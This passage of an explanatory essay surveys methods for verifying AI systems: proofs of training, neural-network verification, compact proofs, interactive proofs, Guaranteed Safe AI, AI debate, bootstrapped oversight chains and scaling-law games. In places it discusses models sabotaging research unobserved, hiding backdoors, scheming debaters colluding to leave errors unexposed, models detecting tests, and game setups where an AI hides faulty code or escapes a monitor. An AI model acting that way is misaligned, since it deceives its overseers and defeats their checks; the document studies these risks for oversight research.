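A regulator who doubts a company's account of a training run could repeat the run, but this would cost as much as the original and require the company to hand over its data. Cryptographic proofs avoid both problems. The company first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from its data, its training code and the network's starting weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It can't swap in different data later, because it can't feasibly find other data that gives the same string. After training, it publishes a proof that the committed code, run on the committed data, produces the final weights. Checking this proof is far faster than repeating the training, and anyone can do it. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals neither the data nor the weights.

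These proofs are usually sound in a weaker sense than a Lean proof. A false claim may have a proof that the checker accepts, but finding that proof would take more computing power than anyone has, provided certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proofs. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. Proving that a finished model gave a particular answer takes less computation. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported doing this for a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes.

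A proof of training wouldn't help the engineer find the fault in her scoring code, because it would show only that the company ran the code as written, including the fault. A proof about a particular answer shows a customer that the answer came from the model that auditors tested and not from a cheaper substitute, but it doesn't show that the answer is right.

### Bounding an output over a range of inputs

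Formal verification of a neural network means proving that its output meets a specification for every input in a stated range. Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

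Suppose the specification is that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Testing a million pairs of inputs would find no violation, but it would leave infinitely many pairs untested. A verifier can calculate with ranges instead:

1. *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁ both lie between −1 and 1.
2. The ReLUs replace negative values with 0, so *h*₁ and *h*₂ both lie between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum, *y*, therefore lies between 0 and 2.

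This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it allows *h*₁ and *h*₂ to both be 1, which can't happen. The verifier can tighten it by splitting the problem into two cases. If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, then *h*₂ is 0 and *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. Otherwise *h*₁ is 0 and *y* = *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1. So *y* never exceeds 1, and the two cases are a certificate that anyone can check by hand.

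Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers avoid most of these by tightening the bounds first and splitting only where they must. But Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether some input in the range violates the specification is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Their proof turns Boolean formulas into networks. If *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1, for example, then

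1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1 and 0 when none is, so a single ReLU can compute "or". A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly solve every problem in NP, which most complexity theorists think is impossible.

Any input that makes a network violate its specification is a short certificate of the violation. If NP and co-NP differ, as most theorists expect, some networks that meet their specifications have no short certificate showing that they do.

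An annual competition indicates the sizes of the networks that researchers try to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,618 problems on 553 networks. Eleven teams entered, up from eight a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The networks ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million, though a tool may run out of time on a network of any size.

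The largest network was an image classifier, and some of its problems allowed changes to only a single pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify for their size. One benchmark includes two that classify images, with 68,000 to 76,000 weights each. Because of this difficulty, its designers limited them to two or three layers and replaced a standard component. For each image, the tools had to prove that changing every colour value by up to 1/255 of its range could not change the label. Such a proof covers only that image, and it doesn't show that the network labelled it correctly.

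A tool that claims a violation has to supply an input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. They don't require a proof when a tool claims there is no violation, and they generally don't know the right answer, so they catch a false claim of this kind only if another tool finds a violation. This matters more when AI writes the tools. Webbe and Bak built vibecheck, which came second, in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Anyone who can't read vibecheck's code has to judge it by its record, as with any AI reviewer.

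Rounding can make it doubtful whether a reported violation is real. Earlier competitions accepted violations that met the conditions only approximately, so one tool could prove a claim, another could "refute" it, and both could be counted as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a violation refutes another tool's proof only if it meets the conditions exactly on a fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results in borderline cases may still depend on how the computer runs the network.

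### Proving accuracy from an explanation

A proof of accuracy has to cover the whole distribution of inputs, not just the inputs near one image. Running a network on every possible input proves its accuracy, but the number of inputs soon becomes unmanageable. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether understanding how a network works can shorten the proof. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. This task has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, which is few enough to check them all.

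The researchers worked out how one transformer did the task and confirmed that the others worked the same way. A transformer uses attention weights to set how much each part of the input affects the output. These transformers gave each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, then copied the most heavily weighted number to the output.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to varying degrees. Each has a program that calculates a number from the network's weights and a proof that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The table compares three of the strategies.

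| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation to skip most of those too | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second strategy works because if one of these transformers is right on certain simpler inputs, it must also be right on mixtures of them. In general, shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, and without that understanding they often proved almost nothing. Among the shortest proofs, those based on a more faithful explanation tended to prove a higher accuracy.

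A wrong explanation can only lower the accuracy that such a proof guarantees, not make the proof false, because the proof assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. An AI model could therefore supply the explanation without anyone having to trust it. This is much better than scoring an explanation with another model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess causal explanations from any source. Someone still has to turn the explanation into a precise proof strategy.

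In 2024, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues extended the method to another small task, using networks trained to combine elements of a mathematical group. For one group, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. Explanations from earlier research gave no useful bound on accuracy, which exposed gaps in them.

Assuming the worst becomes a serious problem as networks grow. Suppose an explanation ignores 1,000 small effects, each of which raises or lowers the output by 0.01. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.3. A proof that can't rule out all of them pointing the same way has to allow for a total of 10. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified three parts of a transformer separately. The error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger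 than the real one, which made the proof worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, a large network could be highly accurate without any short proof that it is. They suggest estimating typical errors instead, but an estimate could be wrong, so it wouldn't provide the guarantee that a proof does.

*Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a different approach to toy networks. An automated tool extracts a network's algorithm as a Python program, and a formal proof shows that the program adds numbers correctly. The proof applies to the original network only if someone also proves that the network and the program always give the same outputs. People could avoid that step by using the program instead.

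All of these tasks have exact right answers. Nobody could prove the accuracy of a chatbot's medical advice this way, because nobody has an exact description of the questions it will get or of what counts as a good answer.

### Proofs supplied by the learner

People can estimate a network's accuracy without a proof if they have random examples with known answers. If it gets 80% of 10,000 such examples right, its true accuracy is very probably within one percentage point of 80%. But this doesn't show whether another network of the same type could have reached 95%.

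Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues studied this problem in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021). In an interactive proof, a verifier questions an untrusted prover and checks the replies. Here the prover offers a prediction rule *h* from an agreed class of rules, and the verifier should accept it only if

error(*h*) ≤ lowest error of any rule in the class + ε

where ε is a small allowance. The verifier may make a mistake, but only with a small stated probability, however the prover behaves. For some classes, checking a rule this way takes far fewer examples than learning one. For at least one class, it takes nearly as many. The classes in the paper are simple mathematical functions, not large neural networks, and the verifier needs labelled examples it can trust. Even a rule that passes may be wrong about any particular input.

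Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues dealt with particular inputs in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). They trained a small transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove each answer to a simple verifier. For 84 and 30, the model should answer 6 and supply the equation

84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6

The verifier checks the equation and confirms that 6 divides both numbers. Anything that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left side of the equation, and hence 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

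Training makes it likely that the model can prove that a typical answer is correct, but the guarantee comes from the verifier, which rejects wrong answers from any model. The verifier certifies one answer at a time, so it doesn't guarantee what the model will do next. The method also works only for tasks that already have a sound verifier, which excludes most of the engineer's work.

### What a model will try to do

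The most important safety claims are about a model's aims in new situations, such as whether it would sabotage research if it expected nobody to notice. Nobody has defined "aims" exactly in terms of a network's weights or outputs, or specified the range or distribution of "new situations". Some narrower claims can be stated exactly, for example, that a model never outputs a particular command. But a model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, and nobody understands a large model well enough to prove much about its behavior on all of them.

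A search that finds no bad behaviour does not prove that there is none. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that, under cryptographic assumptions, trained models can contain hidden flaws that nobody can find efficiently.

Sometimes certifying simpler software around the model is enough. If every command has to pass through a short program that blocks a forbidden command, a proof that the program works correctly shows that the forbidden command can't get through, whatever the model outputs.

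### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of guarantee from software to AI systems' effects on the world. Their proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it won't.

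Suppose an AI system controls a pump that fills a water tank. According to the world model, the level rises by at most 2 cm a minute. The specification is that the level never exceeds 100 cm. The system reads the level every minute and switches off the pump at 95 cm or above. A verifier can prove that the level stays below 97 cm, because a reading just under 95 cm allows only one more minute of filling. If a storm adds 10 cm a minute, the tank may overflow even though the proof is valid.

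Similarly, one benchmark in the 2026 competition required tools to prove that a small network would keep a drone stable. A second small network computed the drone's motion by approximating the real physics, so the proofs are about that approximation.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide enough confidence in powerful AI systems. Users found ways around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite months of testing. They also note that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The example supports using mathematical models, but bridge builders rely on estimates and safety margins, not proofs that a bridge can't fall.

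### Objections and replies

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive critiques. Dickson mainly objects that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. For example, engineers used formal verification on software that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself.

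Dickson also argues that the most serious AI threats are too complex to model. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The prediction would also require detailed initial measurements of the body, and mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain took 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson doubts that AI will solve these problems in time, because a system able to do so might already be dangerous. Hatfield-Dodds says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such guarantees in biology would take something like a thousand years of progress.

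Dickson's last objection is that a customer can't tell whether a proof describes the system she is using, whether that is a physical machine or a remote chatbot. Cryptographic proofs could confirm which model produced an answer, if they came to need little enough computation to be practical. They wouldn't help with a physical machine, which someone would have to inspect.

Martinez Suñe, who now works on a British programme based on the proposal, replied that Dickson was wrong to say its advocates expect a failure rate of zero. The specification can allow a small probability of harm, and the verifier can give a bound instead of a strict proof. The correction is fair, but Dickson's main objection still stands because a bound on the probability of harm is only as reliable as the world model behind it.

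Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, replied that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems to be verifiable. Engineers can do this for the tank's controller, but not for the weather or the people who use an AI system. The proposal therefore uses a deliberately cautious world model, which allows for more than will really happen. If the model allowed for 10 cm of storm water a minute as well as the pump's 2 cm, the controller would have to stop the pump and open a drain much earlier. If it allowed for any inflow, however large, it would cover every storm, but no controller could satisfy the specification.

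The disagreement is mostly about whether people can find a world model between these extremes for the threats that matter. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could construct such a model of human psychology, since the approach is supposed to cover AI systems that might manipulate people. Neither side has shown what such a model would look like, and it is up to the proposal's supporters to produce one.

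The guarantee depends on the world model, which a monitor can test while the system is in use. If the tank's level rose by 12 cm in a minute, a monitor could warn that the proof no longer applied. Monitoring would therefore be useful even if people believed they had a guarantee, though another critical comment on the same reply argues that it would then be pointless.

### The programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple designed it to show that AI could control systems such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. He later cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI because general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025).

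In 2026, Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as the programme's director, and he became an adviser. Her revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, says that an international agreement to release powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" is now less likely to come in time. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and on tools that help AI agents write formal proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme cancelled a second round of funding for applications to physical systems, though projects from the first round continue. It has put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices.

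ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI progress, not to the critics' objections. But the new projects mainly involve software and hardware, where formal verification has already had successes such as seL4. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both support that kind of work. The more ambitious claim, that people can get useful guarantees about what a powerful AI system does in the world, remains largely untested, and the programme is due to end in 2027.

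Ammann expects that as AI agents write more of the proofs, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the programme therefore funds tools that help people examine these, for example by looking for hidden assumptions and unusual cases, though AI would do some of that work too.

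## Debate and interactive proofs with a weak judge

Some claims can be stated exactly but have no known short certificate. A weak verifier can still check many of them with an interactive proof if its questions would force a lying prover to guess or contradict itself.

### A bluff that gets harder each round

Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him. A colleague says that one is red and the other green, and he suspects that she is bluffing. They can settle the matter as follows:

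1. He shows her one ball, then puts both behind his back.
2. He secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he brings out the other ball, and if it lands tails, he brings out the same one.
3. She says whether he switched.

She is right every time if the colours differ, but if the balls look the same to her too, she has to guess. Her chance of guessing right in all *n* rounds is then (1/2)ⁿ, which is 1 in 1,024 after 10 rounds and about one in a million after 20.

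The man never sees the difference himself, but he can mark her answers because he knows whether he switched the balls, just as the engineer's colleague knows which faults she planted. The test fails if she can predict his choices, for example because he switches every second time. Even a sound test shows him only that she can tell the balls apart. If one ball has a scratch that only she has noticed, she will pass even if both balls are red. To accept her claim about colour, he has to assume that the balls don't differ in any other way.

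### Checking a total that nobody could add up

Questions can also replace a certificate that would be too long to read. Suppose a prover claims that no values of its 60 variables make a Boolean formula true. Checking every assignment would take 2⁶⁰ steps, or about 10¹⁸. The verifier can do this instead:

1. It turns the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 for assignments that make the formula true and 0 for all others. For example, "*a* or *b*" becomes 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The prover's claim is now that the polynomial's values over all 2⁶⁰ assignments add up to 0.
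2. The prover adds up the values over the last 59 variables and leaves the first as an unknown, *x*. This gives a polynomial in *x* alone, and the verifier checks that its values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 add up to the claimed total.
3. If the claimed total is false, the correct polynomial would fail that check, so the prover has to send a wrong one. The verifier picks a random number *r* and asks the prover to justify the polynomial's value at *x* = *r* in the same way, with the second variable as the unknown.
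4. After 60 rounds, every variable has a number, and the verifier calculates the original polynomial's value itself.

Both sides work with remainders after division by a prime *p* larger than 2⁶⁰. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so a wrong polynomial has the right value at a random *r* with probability at most *d*/*p*. If *d* is 10, the chance that the last calculation fails to reveal a false claim after all 60 rounds is at most 600/*p*, less than one in 10¹⁵.

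Shamir (1992) built on this method in *IP = PSPACE* to prove that a verifier with limited time can check exactly the problems in PSPACE this way. These are the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. They include all problems in NP and co-NP, and questions such as who wins a board game of limited length if both sides play perfectly.

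Shamir's theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power, but it requires an exact mathematical claim and a verifier whose random choices the prover can't foresee. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the theorem is false when the answer depends on a black box, such as a person's judgment. The verifier can ask a person whether a contract clause is fair, but it has no polynomial for that opinion, so it has nothing to evaluate at a random number.

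A second prover can replace the algebra. Barrington and Maciel (2000) explain in *IP = PSPACE* that a verifier that asks random questions can decide the same problems as a game against a clever opponent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that competing provers can help a verifier even when it relies on human judgment.

### How AI debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI models with such a game:

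1. Two models, A and B, receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A person reads the debate and decides which model gave the most true, useful information.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so each model learns to expose the other's mistakes.

After training, a model can answer questions without a debate. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

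Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose A claims that there are 170 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. The judge asks A to split its total between the numbers up to 500 and the rest. A says 95 and 75. The first count is right, but the second should be 73, so B challenges it. A then has to split the 75 between two smaller ranges, and B again picks a false count. After about ten steps, A is making a false claim about whether a single number is prime, and the judge tests that number. If A had said 168 and split it correctly, B would have had nothing false to challenge. The judge does a few additions and tests one number, although the full argument for the total covers 1,000 numbers.

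Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect play, such a game can answer any question in PSPACE, even though the judge has limited time. The proof assumes that the models have unlimited computing power and that the judge correctly applies a fixed rule to the finished debate. In the example, B has to know the true count in every range. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy, because real models won't play perfectly and real judges make mistakes.

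In a debate about the engineer's scoring code, B could win by naming an answer that the code scores incorrectly. If B doesn't find one, A wins and the fault remains.

The 2018 experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that received only six pixels of each image. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. In the debate, an honest program and a lying one each argued for a digit and took turns revealing pixels. The honest program won on 88.9% of the images, even though an image counted as a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. Its win rate fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance. Neither program could lie about a pixel's colour, which is a large advantage over debates in words.

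### Errors that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report on debates between people about physics questions and describe a way to win that the theorem does not account for. A dishonest debater can make an argument that contains a fatal error without either side knowing where the error is. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

A simple example is a number that is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows both models that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A still claims that the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of the claims about the ranges must be false, but B can't tell which without factoring the number. If B challenges a range that contains no factor, A divides that range again, and all of its claims about the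 new ranges are true.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would fool a careful judge, because an honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. A debater builds such an argument by picking a plausible subclaim that has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, and repeating this many times. Ten independent subclaims of this kind have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of all being true, but the debater can't say which ones are false.

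An honest argument can be as long as a dishonest one, and a dishonest opponent can claim that it must contain an error somewhere. The judge sees much the same debate whether the argument is honest or not. Random checks help little, because if one of an argument's 1,000 steps is wrong, checking 100 of them finds the error only 10% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for such checks to find an error, or robust enough to survive a few errors. In complexity terms, limiting the debaters' computing power reduces what debate can establish from PSPACE to MA, the class of claims with a short certificate that a randomised checker can test. By their analogy, debate can then establish roughly what certificates can, except that a person's judgment can settle individual steps.

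### Debate with limited computing power

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) avoid obfuscation by making A write out the whole argument. B names a step it thinks is wrong, and a person checks only that step. They call this doubly-efficient debate because both the honest model and the judge need little computation. The honest model can win even against a liar with unlimited computing power, using computation that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is.

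People's opinions vary, so in one version of the protocol A gives probabilities. For example, in a review of studies on caffeine and learning, A might predict that three-quarters of people would find a certain study flawed. If B disputes this, a group of people votes on that study, and A loses if the result is too far from its prediction. The guarantee holds only if small errors in such predictions don't add up to a large error in the conclusion.

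People must be able to check every step, which can make the argument far too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model may reach an answer by a short computation, while the version people could judge has too many steps for the model to write out. Exploring only part of that version brings back the obfuscation problem.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to avoid both problems by giving the models different jobs:

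1. The prover states an answer and breaks its argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The prover breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, and the models repeat the process until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

The prover gains points if it names the direction of the estimator's error correctly and loses points if it doesn't, in proportion to the size of the error. Suppose one of four subclaims is false and neither model knows which. The estimator gives each a probability of 0.75. If the prover picks one at random and says that 0.75 is too low, it gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 one time in four:

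3/4 × 0.25 − 1/4 × 0.75 = 0

On average, the prover gains nothing from an error that it can't find either. If the estimator had had to name the false subclaim, as in the original debate game, it would have guessed wrong three times in four.

An honest prover needs an argument in which small doubts about the parts don't create a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is small. If the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is 4. If an argument has 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could leave the conclusion completely in doubt. When every available argument is this fragile, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. This is safer than accepting a false claim, but it could exclude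 many arguments about code, where one wrong line can matter.

Even with a suitable argument, an honest prover's reward may be small. The theorem guarantees an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096. The bound on the estimator's computation also grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim at a level, so the theory assumes only a few subclaims per level. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

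### Experiments with weaker judges

Early experiments with language models gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories they couldn't read. Two copies of a stronger model, which could read the story, argued for different answers and quoted passages that a program had verified. Kenton and colleagues extended such tests to mathematics, coding, logic and images in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. Debate did better, though by less than in earlier work. Judges also did better with debate than alone when they lacked the text, but results on the other tasks were mixed.

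The engineer can read every line of her code but can't follow it, so the mixed results are closer to her situation than the results from tests with hidden stories. The comparison with consultancy may also make debate look better than it is. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that a consultant may look artificially weak because it has to defend an answer it wouldn't choose. That study compared debate with consultancy and with showing the judge only the answer, on tasks where researchers could verify the results, and found that debate helped weaker judges. A company needs debate least for verifiable tasks, but the judge's accuracy can be measured directly only on those tasks.

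*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested people and AI models as judges of debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries, in five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with AI judges. People corrected their judgments after debates, but the AI results were uneven. The table shows results for two AI judges given no special instructions about prior beliefs, alongside the earlier results.

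| Experiment | Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits from six pixels, 2018 | Small neural network | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| Hidden stories, 2024 | Weaker language model | 48% | 76% |
| Hidden stories, 2024 | People | 60% | 88% |
| Scientific discoveries, 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% |
| Scientific discoveries, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% |

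Neither 2026 result is strong. The p-value was 0.044 for GPT-5.2's gain and 0.068 for Claude Sonnet 4's loss. If debate had no effect, about one in 20 experiments would still give a value below 0.05. The finding about people is more encouraging, because Irving and colleagues had worried that judges would keep their existing beliefs. But ten discoveries are a narrow basis for a claim about debate in general.

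Cooperation may suit the weakest judges better than competition. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved results by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge, but lowered them by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger ones. The figures come from one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. A cooperative format also does not reward either model for exposing an error that both benefit from ignoring.

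### What the judge still has to trust

A debate's outcome can depend on one final judgment, so the judge has to get it right. A low average error rate doesn't ensure this, because even if a judge is wrong about only 1% of the questions a debate might end on, a liar that knows which ones they are can steer debates towards them. Something similar happened in the 2018 experiment, where the judge's ordinary errors were spread over many digits but successful lies were concentrated on 8s and 9s. A majority vote among several people wouldn't correct a mistaken belief that most of them share. Irving and colleagues also expect a reward model to judge most debates, though people can test it by judging a sample of the same debates.

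The opponent has to be able to find the error and have a reason to reveal it. Irving and colleagues suggest using copies of one model to keep the sides evenly matched, but a copy is likely to miss the same errors. Training could also weaken the opponent, because models that are both honest for a long time may lose the ability to refute lies, and lying may then become a winning strategy again. The competitive reward discourages collusion during training, but two scheming models might still leave each other's errors unexposed if they expected to gain more by it later.

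Debate also requires a question that can be broken into parts the judge can check. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90% confident of a claim even when they couldn't write out an argument for it that a layperson could verify. An experienced researcher may distrust a result because it resembles others that failed, and there is no obvious way to turn that feeling into a step the judge can check. Existing protocols also have trouble combining pieces of evidence that depend on one another.

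*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out what a company would have to show before relying on debate to stop an AI research agent from sabotaging its work. The agent must have become good at debating, and that skill must imply that it is mostly honest. It must also stay honest after release, which continued training is meant to ensure. Finally, the agent's work must tolerate some errors. Experiments that others will repeat may do so, but a single sabotaged change to the code that trains the next model could do lasting damage.

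## Chains in which each model vouches for the next

A company that trusts an AI research agent could use it to check the next model as well as to build it. If the next model passes, it can check the one after that, and people would only ever have to verify the first. This plan, known as bootstrapping, has the form of a proof by induction:

1. Starting case: people establish that model 0 is trustworthy.
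2. Step: if model *N* is trustworthy, it can establish whether model *N* + 1, which is only slightly more capable, is trustworthy too. The company uses model *N* + 1 only if it is.
3. Conclusion: every model the company uses is trustworthy, however capable the models become.

The conclusion follows from the premises only if "trustworthy" means the same thing in all of them. Suppose people find that model 0 is honest about code they can test. An honest model may still approve a dangerous successor because it overlooks something. People therefore also have to establish that model 0 is a good judge of successors and can recognise which of them will be good judges of their own successors.

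The first model in the chain must be simple enough for people to verify and capable enough to judge the next. This involves a trade-off, because people can test a weak model more thoroughly, but a weak model is a poor judge of a stronger one. Carlsmith points out that if people needed a lot of AI help to build the first trustworthy AI researcher, that help would have to come from something other than such a researcher, or the plan would be circular.

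The step from one model to the next could also hold for some models and fail for others. Nine successful steps are weak evidence about the tenth if the tenth model is the first that can tell when someone is testing it. A model that relies on formal proofs to judge its successor also faces a logical obstacle.

Finally, small changes can add up. Suppose each model accepts a successor that passes two more bad answers in every hundred than it does itself, because it can't detect so small a difference. After ten steps, the newest model passes 20 more in every hundred than the first. A company that compared each model only with its predecessor would miss this drift. It could catch it by testing every model on the same set of human-marked answers.

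### What ten steps at 95% assume

Suppose each step has a 95% chance of being right, given that every earlier step was right. The chance that ten steps are all right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

For a 90% chance over ten steps, each step would need to be about 99% reliable, and for a 99% chance, about 99.9%.

The 95% is each step's chance of being right given that the earlier steps were right, so the calculation works even if the steps aren't independent. If 95% were instead each step's overall chance of being right, the chance that all ten were right could be anywhere from 50%, if no two steps ever failed together, to 95%, if all ten always failed together.

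This calculation assumes that every step is equally reliable and that nobody repairs a mistake. If each generation had a 50% chance of correcting an earlier failure, the tenth model would have about a 91% chance of being trustworthy. Such repair is plausible when a model has overlooked a fault in training code. It is much less plausible when a scheming model has built its successor, and it may come too late if an untrustworthy model has already done serious harm.

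Taking smaller steps doesn't necessarily help. If a company halves the size of each step and this halves the risk per step from 5% to 2.5%, it needs twenty steps instead of ten, and the chance that all of them succeed is still about 60%. If halving the step size cuts the risk to a quarter of what it was, or 1.25%, that chance rises to about 78%.

### Nested oversight in four games

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put measured numbers into such a chain. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something. From the results they gave each model two Elo ratings, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

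P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

where *G* and *H* are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini. A Houdini rated 400 points higher should win ten games out of eleven. For each model's general ability, the researchers used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models.

There were four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them.
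- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a working program and the Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays the monitor that tries to stop it. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash narrates the story and decides who won.

Engels and colleagues estimated a chain's chance of success by dividing the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini into equal steps, then multiplying the Guard's chances of winning at each step. Each added step makes the individual games easier for the Guard but adds another game that a Guard could lose. The table shows an invented case in which the final Houdini is 800 points more capable than the first Guard. Each additional point of general ability adds one point to a player's rating in the game, and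 a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability.

| Steps | Gap in ability at each step | Guard's chance at each step | Chance for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Without the Guard's advantage, one step would be best, and its chance of success would be only 1%.

For a gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, Engels and colleagues estimated success rates of 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is close to the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. Success rates generally fell as the gap widened.

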